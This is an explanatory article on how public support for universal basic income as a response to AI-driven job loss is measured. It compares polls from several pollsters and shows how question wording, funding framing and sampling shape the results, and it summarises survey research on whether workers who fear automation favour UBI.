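# Public attitudes toward universal basic income as a response to automation, and how they are measured from surveys and online discussion

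## Basic income, automation and what it means to measure an attitude

Universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to every adult or citizen, without a test of need or a duty to work. Forerunners of the idea date from the eighteenth century, and supporters have wanted it for reasons that include ending poverty, cutting welfare bureaucracy and sharing wealth that earlier generations created. In the past decade, another reason has become prominent in the American discussion, namely that machines and artificial intelligence (AI) may take so many jobs that wages no longer support the population. Pollsters and academics have tried to find out how far the public accepts this argument, some through surveys and others by reading what people write on sites such as Reddit.

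### What counts as a basic income

A common starting point is BIEN's *About basic income*, a short definition from the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), an educational charity. Four features separate UBI from other benefits:

- universal: everyone in the community receives it, whatever their income
- unconditional: recipients need not work, look for work or show that they are poor
- regular: it arrives at fixed intervals, such as monthly, so a one-off grant does not qualify
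- in cash: recipients choose what to spend it on, which excludes food vouchers and free services.

BIEN lists a fifth, that the money goes to each individual and not to the household.

Advocates largely agree on these points. According to Widerquist (2024), in *The Debate Over the Definition of Basic Income*, they disagree about whether high earners must receive the payment on the same terms as low earners, and whether the payment must be large enough to live on. BIEN's definition requires equal terms but sets no minimum amount. Some national organisations insist on a livable amount. Others, such as the Basic Income Canada Network, count means-tested payments as basic income too. Widerquist adds that media and social discussions of the term show "widely divergent and sometimes conflicting" ideas of what it is. This complicates measuring opinion, because of two people who say they favour basic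 income, one may have in mind a small sum for everybody and the other a living income for the poor.

The policy closest to UBI is the negative income tax, which the economist Milton Friedman defended in the 1960s. The state tops up low incomes and withdraws the top-up as earnings rise. In one such scheme, described in an explainer on the LSE blogs, a single person receives up to $16,989 a year, less half of anything he or she earns. Someone who earns $10,000 gets $11,989, and the payment ends at earnings of about $34,000. A UBI of the same size would pay $16,989 regardless of earnings, although the taxes that fund it might take the money back from the better paid. Payments under the negative income tax scheme also depend on the household, because a couple receives at most $24,027, well short of twice the single rate.

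American cities and charities often use another term, guaranteed income. The Stanford Basic Income Lab's page *What is Basic Income?* defines this as unconditional cash for a chosen group, typically residents below an income threshold.

A payment only to displaced workers, meaning people who lost their jobs to machines or software, would be in cash like UBI but would not be universal. Officials would also have to decide why each applicant lost a job, which is often hard to establish. A job guarantee is a government promise of paid work to anyone who wants it, so recipients still have to work for the money. A robot tax is a tax on firms that replace workers with machines or software. It raises money that a government could spend on UBI, retraining or something unrelated, so a voter can consistently support the tax and oppose UBI.

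### The argument from automation

The automation argument for basic income is that machines and software will take over paid work faster than new jobs replace it. Wages would then no longer support many households, including some that keep their jobs, because more competition for the remaining work would lower pay. Most working-age adults have no other large source of income. On this argument, governments must therefore separate income from work, and the most direct way is a payment people receive whether or not they have a job.

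Critics dispute each step. The conclusion also doesn't imply UBI in particular, because a negative income tax would also support people without work, and a job guarantee would provide jobs to replace those lost. Someone may expect mass unemployment and still prefer one of these, so a pollster who asks only about automation will not learn which remedy that person wants.

The argument owes much of its prominence to the technology industry. In a 2019 history of the idea, the political theorist Juliana Bidadanure dates the American revival of UBI to around 2016. That year the start-up incubator Y Combinator, then run by Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, began testing UBI in Oakland, California. The futurist Martin Ford, the former union president Andrew Stern and the former labor secretary Robert Reich all wrote about the policy at about the same time. Bidadanure considers fear of automation,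 especially in and around Silicon Valley, the main cause of the revival, though she also names inequality, insecure work and poverty as important causes.

The entrepreneur Andrew Yang then took the argument into electoral politics, proposing a "Freedom Dividend" of $1,000 a month in his campaign for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination. BIEN says basic income became salient as a way to soften the effects of robotics and AI with that campaign, a few years later than Bidadanure's date. The two accounts are consistent if writers and technologists took up the idea first and Yang brought it to a wider public.

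### Job losses and worry in late 2026

The job losses counted so far are small compared with those the argument predicts. Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) reports figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tracks the layoffs US employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers named AI as a reason for 20,992 job cuts in November 2026 (28% of the month's total), 142,393 in the year to November, and 214,218 since 2023. The monthly figures vary widely, and October's was only 1,265.

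These counts can be too high or too low. Challenger records the reasons employers give without verifying them, and an employer may blame AI because that sounds better than weak sales. The counts also miss jobs that disappear when a firm stops hiring or doesn't replace people who leave. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, makes the point about missed jobs in discussing a similar tally by Goldman Sachs economists, who counted 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026.

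The wider labour market did not collapse. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, found that total announced job cuts were 41% lower in the first eleven months of 2026 than a year earlier. Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported unemployment of 4%, although employers shed jobs that month instead of adding the 90,000 forecasters expected.

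Goldman's Joseph Briggs estimates that up to 9% of US workers could lose their jobs during the transition to AI, as Lichtenberg reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026). Briggs earlier put this at about 15 million people over a decade, roughly seventy times Challenger's count to date. The estimate assumes that AI eventually raises productivity by 15%. Briggs also expects the layoffs to be concentrated in a recession, since companies have historically automated most when the economy slowed. If he is right, a year with few layoffs is weak evidence about the eventual total. Displaced workers may also find other jobs, and the argument for UBI depends on at least some of them remaining permanently unemployed.

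In August 2026, 27% of US workers told the polling firm Gallup that they worried technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points from a year earlier (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*). The question was about the respondent "personally, in the near future", in the wording that Gallup (2023) used when 22% were worried. In February 2026, Gallup asked workers a different question, whether their job was likely to disappear within five years, and 18% thought so (Sanders, 2026). The two results are compatible because people often worry about things they think are unlikely.

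Questions about the whole country produce much higher percentages. In Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people's jobs than 2 years ago* (2026), 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer US jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 79% expected fewer jobs over the next ten years, and YouGov (2026) found 63% in February when it asked about the number of jobs available. It would be odd if more people really expected fewer jobs in ten years than in twenty. Part of the difference may come from the answer options, since Pew let respondents say they were not sure and 14% did. The polls also reached respondents in different ways.

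### Attitudes, answers and comments

All these percentages describe answers to questions, which are easy to mistake for attitudes. A privately held attitude is a person's own leaning for or against something, which nobody else can observe. It may be vague or barely exist, since some people don't think about basic income until an interviewer brings it up.

In a survey, the researcher chooses the topic, the wording and often the possible answers. The wording may include a definition, a price or a reason that the respondent would never have thought of. Some respondents also give the answer they think sounds respectable. People who comment in public choose their own words and when to post them, usually in reply to someone, and they know that strangers will read the comment and may mock it.

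Suppose a bookkeeper mildly likes basic income but has never thought it through. She says yes when a pollster asks whether she supports $1,000 a month for every adult to make up for jobs lost to AI, but no when another pollster mentions the tax rise that would pay for it. On Reddit, she writes one joke about robots. Each of these is an accurate record of something she did, but a researcher still has to infer from them what she thinks.

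A large advantage of surveys is that the researcher decides whom to ask. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection. Gallup (2026) used such a sample in August, telephoning 1,200 randomly selected adults, 507 of them in work. Random selection lets pollsters calculate how much a result could vary by chance. The margin of error at the 95% confidence level was plus or minus four percentage points for the full sample and plus or minus five for a random half of 600 people.

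Gallup asks this question only of workers, so the margin of error matters when judging the seven-point rise in worry. If the 2025 poll reached about as many workers as the earlier one, chance could move the difference between the two years by about six or seven points in either direction. The rise is therefore probably real, but its true size could be well above or below seven points.

Pollsters also keep standing panels, whose members answer many surveys over time. A panel can still supply a probability sample if the company recruits its members by random selection. Ipsos (2026) used such a panel to survey 1,747 adults about AI at work for the research group Epoch AI. An opt-in panel instead consists of people who signed up to answer surveys. YouGov, for instance, ends its results page with an invitation to join its panel and earn money for giving opinions. Pollsters draw respondents from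 an opt-in panel and weight them, which means counting some people's answers more heavily so that the group matches the population in age, education and similar traits. Weighting works to the extent that people who sign up think like people of the same age and education who do not. The usual margin of error does not cover the risk that they think differently.

People decide for themselves whether and how often to comment online, so one person may write hundreds of comments while another with equally firm views writes none. Selection bias is the error that results when the people or comments observed differ systematically from the population of interest. Collecting more comments does not remove this bias, because a larger collection can be skewed in the same way.

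A researcher who works with comments must also decide what to look for in them. Stance is whether a text is for, against or neutral toward a named proposal. Sentiment is whether the emotional tone of a text is positive or negative, whatever it is about. The two can easily come apart where the subject is job loss, as in this invented comment:

> A chatbot replaced my whole team, the bosses kept the savings, and those cowards in Congress still won't pass a basic income. Disgusting.

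The tone is furious, and software that scores emotional words would probably rate the comment as strongly negative. But the stance toward UBI is supportive, since the writer is angry that the policy does not exist. The writer gives no view on a robot tax, so a researcher measuring attitudes toward that proposal would have to label the same comment neutral or set it aside. Anyone who treated negative tone as opposition to UBI would misclassify the comment. If layoffs then prompted many similar comments, support would appear to fall even if it had grown.

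## Opinion polls: how support changes with the question

Poll respondents pick an answer, so pollsters do not have to infer their stance from what they write. But the proposal they are asked to judge differs a great deal from poll to poll. In 2025, two American polls less than four months apart put support for UBI at 62% and 23%. Opinion rarely moves that far in one summer, so most of the difference must come from the questions and who answered them.

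The higher figure is from Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025), which covers a survey the polling firm ran with the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank. Respondents read that many economists expect AI to eliminate millions of jobs, then said whether, if that happened, they would support taxing big technology companies to give every American enough for housing, clothes and food. The lower figure is from AP-NORC (2025), a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC, a research institution at the University of Chicago. Its question, part of a survey on poverty and homelessness, described a regular, unconditional cash payment to everybody and didn't mention AI or a tax.

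Earlier American results lie between these two. Pew Research Center's *Most Americans would favor policies to limit job and wage losses* covers a 2017 survey, from a time when few people outside the technology industry were discussing universal basic income. Gallup and Northeastern University polled Americans later that year and added Britain and Canada in 2019. More recent results come from YouGov's *Nearly half of Britons support introducing a universal basic income*, from 2024, and from Data for Progress, a progressive American think tank that published its figures in July 2026.

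| Poll and date | Sample | What respondents judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, May 2017 | 4,135 US adults | A federal guaranteed income for all citizens "to meet basic needs", if robots and computers can do many human jobs | 60% favour |
| Gallup and Northeastern, Sept.–Oct. 2017 | 3,297 US adults, by mail | A UBI as support for workers who lose their jobs because of advances in AI | 48% support, 52% do not |
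| Gallup and Northeastern, April–June 2019 | 4,394 US, 3,208 UK and 3,049 Canadian adults, online | A yearly government payment to every adult, as income support for people who lose their jobs to AI | Support: US 43%, UK 77%, Canada 75% |
| YouGov, 2024 | Adults in Britain | Introducing a UBI in the UK | 46% support, 33% oppose |
| Rasmussen Reports, 30 April–4 May 2025 | 1,067 US likely voters | If AI eliminates millions of jobs, a tax on big technology companies to give every American an income "large enough to pay for basic necessities" | 62% support, 22% oppose, 16% not sure |
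| AP-NORC, 21–25 August 2025 | 1,121 US adults | A UBI, described as regular cash for everyone "without work requirements or other conditions" | 23% favour, 46% oppose, 29% neither |
| Data for Progress, July 2026 | US voters | A tax on AI companies to fund UBI | 59% support |

The questions differ in several ways at once, so no gap between two rows measures the effect of a single feature. None of these pollsters randomly split a sample and showed each half a version of the question that differed in one phrase, which would have measured such an effect. Researchers have run randomised tests of other messages about UBI, such as the appeals to equality and family values described in *Basic Income Is More Than a Left-versus-Right Debate* (Mureithi, 2026). Comparing the polls can still rule out some explanations and make others more likely.

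### Automation as a condition and as a reason

AP-NORC's is the only American poll in the table that leaves automation out, and it has the lowest support. Mentioning automation may therefore raise support, and a later Pew poll is consistent with this. In 2020 Pew asked about a UBI of about $1,000 a month for all adult citizens, whether or not they worked, and did not mention robots. Support was 45%, fifteen points below the 2017 figure, and 54% were opposed. But the drop could also have come from other changes, since Pew had added an amount and a reminder that people would receive the money without working, and it asked during a pandemic.

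Pew in 2017 and Rasmussen both asked respondents what they would want if machines took over many jobs. Someone who thinks this unlikely could support UBI in that case and still consistently tell AP-NORC that he or she opposes it. Pew's 60% is therefore the share of people who would accept a guaranteed income under that condition, not the share who wanted one in 2017.

Rasmussen's question also made that future sound likely by attributing the prediction to many economists. It came last in the survey, after questions on whether AI worried respondents and whether people would use it to empower individuals or to control them. AP-NORC asked about UBI just after asking whether personal choices or unfair systems keep people poor. Neither pollster tested whether the earlier questions changed the answers about UBI.

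Gallup instead presented automation as the reason for the payment, which makes its results harder to interpret because it is unclear who would get the money. The 2019 definition has the government paying every adult, but also describes the payment as support for people who lose their jobs to AI. One respondent might picture a true UBI and another a kind of unemployment benefit. Gallup's article on the 2017 survey describes a third version, in which only adults below an income threshold would qualify. Of the three, only a payment to every adult would meet BIEN's definition.

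Support was twelve points lower in Gallup's 2017 poll than in Pew's, although the polls were only a few months apart and both mentioned automation. Mentioning AI is evidently not enough to produce a majority. One plausible reason for the gap is that Pew described a more drastic situation, in which machines could do many of the jobs people now have, whereas Gallup's respondents could imagine modest job losses. Pew's phrase about meeting basic needs may also have raised support.

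American support in the Gallup series fell from 48% in 2017 to 43% in 2019, but this is weak evidence that people changed their minds. Gallup ran the 2017 survey by mail and the 2019 survey online. The pattern by education also reversed. In 2017, support was 51% among Americans without a bachelor's degree and 42% among those with one. In 2019, it was 38% among people who had gone no further than high school and 54% among those whose highest degree was a bachelor's. Opinion seldom reverses like that in under two years, so the change of method or wording probably affected who said yes.

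### Who pays

Rasmussen and Data for Progress also told respondents that technology companies would be taxed to fund the programme. Few respondents would expect to pay such a tax themselves. Gallup's follow-up questions, asked only of UBI supporters, suggest that this matters. In 2017, 80% of American supporters agreed that the companies benefiting most from AI should pay higher taxes to fund the programme, but only 46% were willing to pay higher personal taxes for it. Since 48% of adults supported UBI, about 22% both supported it and were willing to pay more tax for it.

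The same calculation changes the comparison between countries in 2019. Support was 34 points higher in Britain than in the United States, but 75% of American supporters were willing to pay higher taxes for UBI, compared with 53% of British and 49% of Canadian supporters.

| 2019, share of all adults | US | UK | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support UBI | 43% | 77% | 75% |
| Support UBI and would pay higher taxes for it (calculated) | 32% | 41% | 37% |

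Most of the extra support in Britain and Canada thus came from people who did not want to pay more tax for the policy. Gallup suggests that the two countries' stronger welfare states explain their higher support. That may be right, but an established welfare state might also make people more likely to expect the government to fund UBI from existing revenue. The American figure of 32% is higher than the 22% in 2017 even though overall support was lower, which is another reason not to treat the two surveys as a trend.

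Pew Research Center also raised the issue of cost when it asked who is responsible for workers displaced by machines. Half of respondents said the government, even if it had to raise taxes substantially, and 49% said individuals. Support for government responsibility was ten points lower than support for the guaranteed income in the same survey. The mention of taxes cannot explain the whole difference, because a government can look after displaced workers without paying everyone.

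Naming technology companies as the payer may appeal particularly to people on the right. In 2017 only 28% of Republicans supported UBI in Gallup's poll, and 38% in Pew's. *AI-Driven Job Loss Is Coming*, an opinion article in The Western Journal by two Heartland staff members, reports that 60% of self-described conservatives in Rasmussen's poll were in favour. The comparison is imperfect because conservatives and Republicans are not quite the same group, and attitudes toward large technology firms may have hardened in eight years. But Gallup's results also fit this explanation, since 74% of Republicans who supported UBI wanted the companies to pay and just 29% would pay more themselves.

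Heartland opposes UBI, and Rasmussen Reports quotes its research fellow Jack McPherrin calling the programme "socialistic". Sponsors usually gain most from results that favour their own side, and the 62% does not favour Heartland's. But McPherrin and a colleague wrote in The Western Journal that the level of support should alarm anyone who values limited government, and an alarming number is useful to an organisation that wants to rouse its readers. Whatever the motive, the question favours UBI because it presents a threat and a generous payment funded by somebody else. It does not mention that recipients could stop working.

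Support also depends on who would be taxed. In March 2026, the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked Americans how they would fund a programme to protect workers from AI. Its report, *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*, found that 49% preferred a tax on the companies that profit most from AI, while 27% preferred a tax on people with more than $50 million. Both options spare ordinary taxpayers, so the preference for the first suggests that respondents want those they hold responsible for the job losses to pay, and not just the rich.

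Data for Progress comes closest to separating support for the policy from support for its funding. It asked voters about a tax on AI companies to fund four different programmes. Support was 74% for job training for displaced workers, 74% for a job creation programme, 70% for expanded unemployment insurance and 59% for UBI. The funding source was the same each time, so it cannot explain why UBI came last, eleven points behind unemployment insurance. A majority of voters still supported UBI.

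British polling shows most clearly that people can support UBI while doubting that it is affordable. In YouGov's 2024 poll, 46% supported introducing UBI, but only 23% thought the government could afford it and 56% thought it could not. At least half of the supporters therefore either thought it unaffordable or did not know. Majorities of Labour and Liberal Democrat voters, the two groups most in favour, also thought it unaffordable.

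YouGov had asked the same questions in 2022, when 35% thought UBI was affordable. Two years later that share had fallen to 23%, which YouGov attributes to worry about the public finances. Support for the principle held up better, with supporters' lead over opponents shrinking from 20 points to 13.

The British supporters also disagreed about the amount. Half wanted a payment that covers basic living costs without other income, and 45% wanted one that covers only some of those costs. So only about 23% of Britons backed a livable sum, which some campaigners consider essential to the definition of a basic income. Pew and Rasmussen asked about an income that meets basic needs, so respondents who supported it had at least accepted a payment of about that size.

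### Respondents without an opinion

AP-NORC let people say they neither favoured nor opposed UBI, and 29% did. Gallup's figures add up to 100% without an undecided group. *Dimensions of controversy* (Gielens, Roosma and Achterberg, 2024) cites earlier research that most of the European public is unaware of the debate and has not formed an opinion. If a poll has no middle option, people without an opinion must choose a side or skip the question.

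This could explain much of the difference between AP-NORC's 2025 poll and Gallup's 2017 poll. Opposition was fairly close, at 46% in AP-NORC's poll and 52% in Gallup's, but support was 23% and 48%. If most of the people who told AP-NORC "neither" would have said yes when pressed, the two polls would nearly agree. Nobody knows how they would have answered, so these figures are not good evidence that American support for UBI halved in eight years.

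The gap between AP-NORC and Rasmussen is too large for this explanation. Even if all of AP-NORC's undecided 29% had favoured UBI, support would have reached only 52%, ten points below Rasmussen's figure. Excluding the undecided from both polls widens the gap slightly, with support at 33% in AP-NORC's poll and 74% in Rasmussen's. Something else must account for a good part of it, such as the mention of job losses, the tax on technology companies, the absence of any reference to work requirements, or the choice of likely voters instead of all adults.

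Such adjustments also help when comparing British polls with each other. Gallup found 77% support in 2019, and YouGov found 46% in 2024. Excluding people who gave no definite answer raises YouGov's figure to 58%, which closes about 12 points of the 31-point gap. The rest could come from Gallup's reference to AI, five years of economic trouble or the different samples.

### Jobs or income

All the questions so far let respondents approve of UBI without giving anything up. Support for cash is lower when pollsters make people choose between policies. The best-known example is a survey by two non-profits, the Windfall Trust and the Collective Intelligence Project. Perrigo (2026) reported it for *TIME* in *People Want Jobs, Not UBI*, and the Collective Intelligence Project gives its own account in *Built on Shared Knowledge*. Blue Rose set jobs against income in its March survey, and respondents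 to Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* could choose as many policies as they liked.

| Poll and date | Sample | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Rose Research, 11 March 2026 | 6,594 Americans on web panels | Government creates "good-paying jobs" for workers displaced by AI; government gives people money directly to meet basic needs; neither | 54% jobs, 17% income, 15% neither, 14% not sure |
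| Windfall Trust and Collective Intelligence Project, published April 2026 | 1,041 people in 64 countries | A "Guaranteed Jobs Society" with shorter hours and better conditions; a "Guaranteed Income Society" where work is no longer central | 52% jobs, 39% income, 9% no preference |
| Verasight, 3–8 June 2026 | 1,000 US adults | Any number of policies from a list | 39.9% a tax on AI companies and data centres, paid out to all Americans; 37.3% free retraining; 36.3% easier unemployment benefits |

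The headline in *TIME* goes further than the evidence, because people who choose jobs over income may still support a guaranteed income. When Pew asked about the two policies separately in 2017, 60% of respondents favoured a guaranteed income and 58% favoured a federal programme that would pay people to do tasks even if machines could do them faster and more cheaply. At least 18% must therefore have favoured both.

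Pew's two policies were about equally popular, while respondents in the Blue Rose survey chose jobs over income by three to one. Having to choose between them is one likely cause of the difference, but the surveys also described the jobs differently. Pew described work that machines could do better, which sounds almost pointless. Blue Rose contrasted good-paying jobs with money for basic needs, so the jobs option probably sounded like the higher income. Blue Rose's income option did not mention UBI or a payment to everyone, and respondents who preferred a large universal payment to a job could not say so.

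The international survey was slanted in a similar way. It paired jobs with shorter hours and better conditions, and guaranteed income with a society in which work was no longer central. Someone might want the income but dislike that society. North American respondents were also much more evenly divided than the overall sample, with 47.2% choosing jobs and 40.8% choosing income. Excluding people who chose neither, 54% of North American respondents in this survey chose jobs, compared with 76% of respondents in the Blue Rose survey.

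Part of that difference may come from the sample. The Collective Intelligence Project recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay, and 67% of them were under 35. It describes the exercise as a structured dialogue, not a representative poll. Its percentages are better evidence that the same order of preference recurs in many countries than they are of the size of the majority in any one country.

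The circumstances that respondents imagine could also matter, since a job guarantee makes more sense if useful jobs remain. Blue Rose asked 12,000 Americans about a world where robots and AI do almost all paid work. Ramamurti reports in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* that they still preferred a job guarantee to UBI. Middle-aged respondents were more evenly split, and people who had voted for Joe Biden in 2020 and Kamala Harris in 2024 leaned toward UBI. In the March 2026 survey, Harris voters chose jobs by 57% to 21%. The comparison is rough because the two groups of voters overlap but are not the same. Still, some Democrats may prefer jobs during layoffs and UBI once little paid work is left.

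Blue Rose's purpose is relevant to how it framed the choice. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), a response from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, calls the firm's report a Democratic Party messaging document. The criticism has a basis in the slides, which end by comparing videos by how much each increases support for Democrats. The sample script also promises a guaranteed new job to anyone who loses one to AI. An early slide says that voters do not want the government to "hand out checks", but the question behind this conclusion described jobs more attractively. The result may still be right, and Data for Progress also found more support for job programmes than for UBI, but the wording makes the three-to-one ratio a poor estimate of how far jobs are ahead.

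On Verasight's list, a payment to all Americans led retraining by 2.6 percentage points, but the margin of error was 3.1, so the two were effectively level. In the Data for Progress poll, retraining led UBI by fifteen points. Verasight called the payment a "dividend", which may sound like a return on something people own, whereas "basic income" may sound like welfare. Verasight also attached the tax on AI companies only to the payment, while Data for Progress attached it to every programme. Verasight's retraining option was about using AI safely and effectively, and was not specifically for people who had lost their jobs.

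The difference between Verasight's 39.9% in June and Data for Progress's 59% in July does not show that support jumped, because Verasight asked people to tick boxes on a long list. People who left the box empty may have opposed the policy, had no view or felt they had ticked enough boxes.

Support for cash can vary within a single survey depending on the alternatives offered. The Collective Intelligence Project asked participants what they would want for their community if AI automated many jobs. Free public services such as healthcare and housing came first with 57%, and direct cash came last with 10%. When the survey asked how a global fund for AI wealth should deliver its resources, 67% chose cash sent straight to people, and 9% chose government grants or better public services.

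The organisers suspect that participants want public services but do not trust governments to provide them, and 56% said they distrusted their government. The difference between the questions may be enough to explain the different answers. The first let people assume that the services would exist and work, while the second made them think about who would handle the money. Either way, a campaigner could quote either figure as the public's view of cash payments. Participants were also doubtful about universality. When money is short, 55% would rather give more to fewer people in genuine need than spread it thinly.

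### Arguments before the answer

Voters in a real campaign would hear both sides before deciding. The Center for Shared AI Prosperity (CSAIP), which works with Blue Rose, tried to imitate this when it tested 79 economic policies on 56,000 people, as described in *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026). Respondents read very short arguments for and against a policy and then had to support or oppose it, with no undecided option.

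CSAIP reports net support, which is the percentage in favour minus the percentage against. Respondents had to choose a side, so the two percentages add up to 100 and the share in favour is 50 plus half the net score. A policy at +15 therefore has 57.5% support, and one at +40 has 70%. Net scores from other polls do not convert this way. Rasmussen's result for UBI is also +40, but with 62% in favour, because 16% were unsure. Ranking policies from different pollsters by net support mixes the two kinds of score.

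After the arguments, 61 of the 79 policies had more supporters than opponents, and 48 had a net score of at least +15. Policies on work and training did clearly better than the other three categories, including income support and safety nets. CSAIP highlights strong support for job retraining and compensation for workers affected by automation, which agrees with the Data for Progress ranking. However, the category result does not measure support for UBI itself, and a category that does poorly overall can contain popular policies.

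The test also gives some reason to doubt that mentioning AI makes a policy more popular. Of the 48 policies that referred directly to AI, 31 had majority support. If CSAIP counted majorities in the same way throughout, 30 of the 31 policies that did not refer directly to AI must have had majority support. These policies served as a baseline and were probably more familiar, which may be why they did better. A fair test would describe the same policy with and without the reference to AI.

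Blue Rose measures support for UBI before and after people read the arguments, but CSAIP reports only the second figure. Readers therefore can't tell whether, for example, an argument that UBI would require higher taxes lowers support by two points or twenty. The scores also reflect the lack of an undecided option, and it would be hard to separate that effect from the effect of the arguments.

CSAIP has its own policy position. *Announcing the Center for Shared AI Prosperity* lists the pollster David Shor, the political strategist Morris Katz and Stef Feldman, a veteran of the Obama and Biden administrations, among the people behind it. *AI Policy Should Focus on Diffusion, Not Redistribution*, in the conservative magazine City Journal, criticises the group for a "progressive vision" that could slow the gains from AI. CSAIP chose which policies to test and which arguments to show against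 them, so a count such as 61 out of 79 depends on its choices. Comparisons between policies are somewhat more reliable, if the opposing arguments were equally strong.

### Three attitudes in one answer

People answering even a neutral question about UBI have to judge several features at once. Gielens and colleagues separated these by asking 1,197 Dutch respondents to rate seven features from 1 (a very bad idea) to 5 (a very good idea). Six of the seven averaged above the midpoint of 3. The most popular, at 3.70, was letting people keep what they earn on top of the basic income. Paying every adult citizen scored 3.24, and having people with higher incomes pay the money back through taxes scored 3.32.

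The exception was dropping the duty to look for work, which scored 2.79. On this feature, 33.7% of respondents were in favour and 45.7% against, and answers varied more than on any other. Many people in the Netherlands apparently like a basic income that lets recipients earn more, but dislike one that doesn't require them to look for work.

The researchers then tested how many separate attitudes lay behind the answers. They used confirmatory factor analysis, a method that checks how well the correlations between answers fit a proposed set of underlying attitudes. A single attitude toward UBI fitted badly. Three fitted best:

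- universalism: whether everyone should receive the payment
- redistribution: whether the payment should be enough to live on, with richer people paying it back through taxes
- unconditionality: whether people should receive it without tests of their income or duties to seek work.

The evidence for treating unconditionality as a separate attitude is stronger than the evidence for separating universalism from redistribution. Adding a second attitude to the model improved its fit far more than adding a third, and only one of the seven questions measured universalism. Even so, self-employed people were more favourable to universalism and less favourable to redistribution than employees were, after the researchers controlled for their other attitudes. The households with the highest incomes were also less favourable to redistribution. These groups might answer a single question about UBI much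 as others do while objecting to different parts of it.

American pollsters stress different parts too. AP-NORC told respondents that recipients would face no work requirements, which is close to the feature the Dutch liked least. Pew in 2017, Gallup and Rasmussen did not mention this, and Rasmussen stressed who would pay and what the money would cover. Other results from the AP-NORC survey suggest that the lack of conditions was an obstacle for its respondents. In that survey, 54% said the government spends too little on people in need, and 54% favoured a larger child tax credit for very low-income families. Yet 55% wanted working-age adults on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, to prove they were working or looking for work. Many of those who opposed UBI must have been willing to help the poor in some other way.

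Wording about work probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 23% and 62%. In the Dutch survey, the job-search feature scored only about half a point lower than the other unpopular ones on a five-point scale, and a third of respondents still liked it. Americans may care more about work requirements than the Dutch, but no pollster has asked them the seven questions separately.

Gielens and colleagues also caution against exaggerating the differences between the three attitudes, because the correlations between them ranged from 0.76 to 0.83 (1 would mean they always went together). Someone who likes one part of UBI usually likes the others. A single question can therefore distinguish general supporters from general opponents reasonably well, but a legislator could not learn from it whether adding a duty to seek work would gain more supporters than it lost. Much of the academic research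 on who supports UBI relies on a European Social Survey question that describes the main features together and asks for one answer.

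## Survey studies: whether people who fear automation favour basic income

If UBI appeals to the public mainly as protection against automation, people who expect a machine to take their job should favour it more than people who feel safe. National polls mix the answers of these two groups, but several research teams have tested the prediction by asking the same people about both automation and UBI and comparing their answers.

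### How the comparison works

Simply comparing support for UBI between workers who fear automation and those who don't can be misleading. Workers who fear automation may have lower incomes, and people with low incomes may like UBI whether or not robots worry them. Researchers therefore use regression, a statistical method that estimates how much support differs between people who differ in fear but are alike in income, age, education and any other characteristics the researchers include. This is called holding those characteristics constant. Regression cannot adjust for things the survey did not ask about. Political ideology matters most here because it could influence both what people fear and which policies they like, and some of the studies leave it out.

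Researchers also have to decide how to measure automation risk. Subjective automation risk is how likely a person thinks a machine or AI is to take their job. Objective automation risk is an expert or statistical estimate of how automatable the person's occupation is. The two can differ widely. For example, experts may consider an insurance clerk's occupation easy to automate, but the clerk may feel safe because her employer has just failed to make new software work.

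### Fear of AI in 27 countries

The largest survey is Risks that Matter, which the OECD (2024), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs every two years. Thomas reports in *Socio‑economic risks in a changing world* that the 2024 wave reached over 27,000 people aged 18 to 64 in 27 countries. The survey company recruited non-probability samples through online panels and by telephone, then used quotas and weights to match each country's population in gender, age, education, income and employment status.

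The OECD asked employed respondents how likely it was that an AI tool like ChatGPT would take over their job within five years. It also asked all respondents to judge twelve possible government responses to technological change, keeping in mind the cost and the benefit to their own families. One of these was a "universal and unconditional basic income" that covers essential living costs.

About 35% of workers thought AI was likely or very likely to take their job, with hardly any difference between education levels. The share ranged from about 20% in Austria and Estonia to over 50% in Turkey and South Korea. The predictions below for a typical worker come from regression models of these data that hold education, household income, job security, sex and age constant and allow for differences between countries.

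| Policy | Support among workers who fear AI replacement | Support among other workers |
|---|---|---|
| Robot tax | about 60% | about 47% |
| UBI | about 55% | about 50% |
| More generous unemployment benefits | nearly half, slightly higher than among other workers | nearly half |
| Retraining | about 53% | over 60% |

Workers who fear that AI will take their job are only about five percentage points more likely to support UBI than other workers. Because the other workers are the larger group and half of them support UBI, they make up more than 60% of the workers who favour it. Even if fear did cause support, doubling the share of fearful workers from 35% to 70% would raise support for UBI by less than two percentage points.

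The gap for robot taxes is much larger, about 13 points. A likely reason is that a robot tax might slow automation and save the worker's job, whereas UBI pays out whether or not the job survives. Workers who expect to benefit from new technology also have a reason to dislike the tax. The result fits the polls in which Americans preferred jobs to income when they had to choose.

Workers who fear automation are less keen on retraining than other workers, although it is supposed to help them. Busemeyer, Gandenberger and colleagues (2022), in *Preferred policy responses to technological change*, suggest that this is because retraining takes time to help and may not help at all, while cash benefits are certain. They also suggest that going back to university is unrealistic for many workers, and that employers may see having attended a training course as a bad sign.

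Busemeyer and colleagues' own evidence comes from the 2020 wave of the OECD survey, in 24 countries. Workers who felt at risk from technology were more supportive of policies that compensate or protect workers, and less supportive of investment in skills and digital infrastructure. But the researchers combined UBI with unemployment benefits, robot taxes and shorter working hours in a single index. In the 2024 data, the gap for robot taxes is more than twice as large as the gap for UBI, so an index like this could rise with fear even if support for UBI hardly changed.

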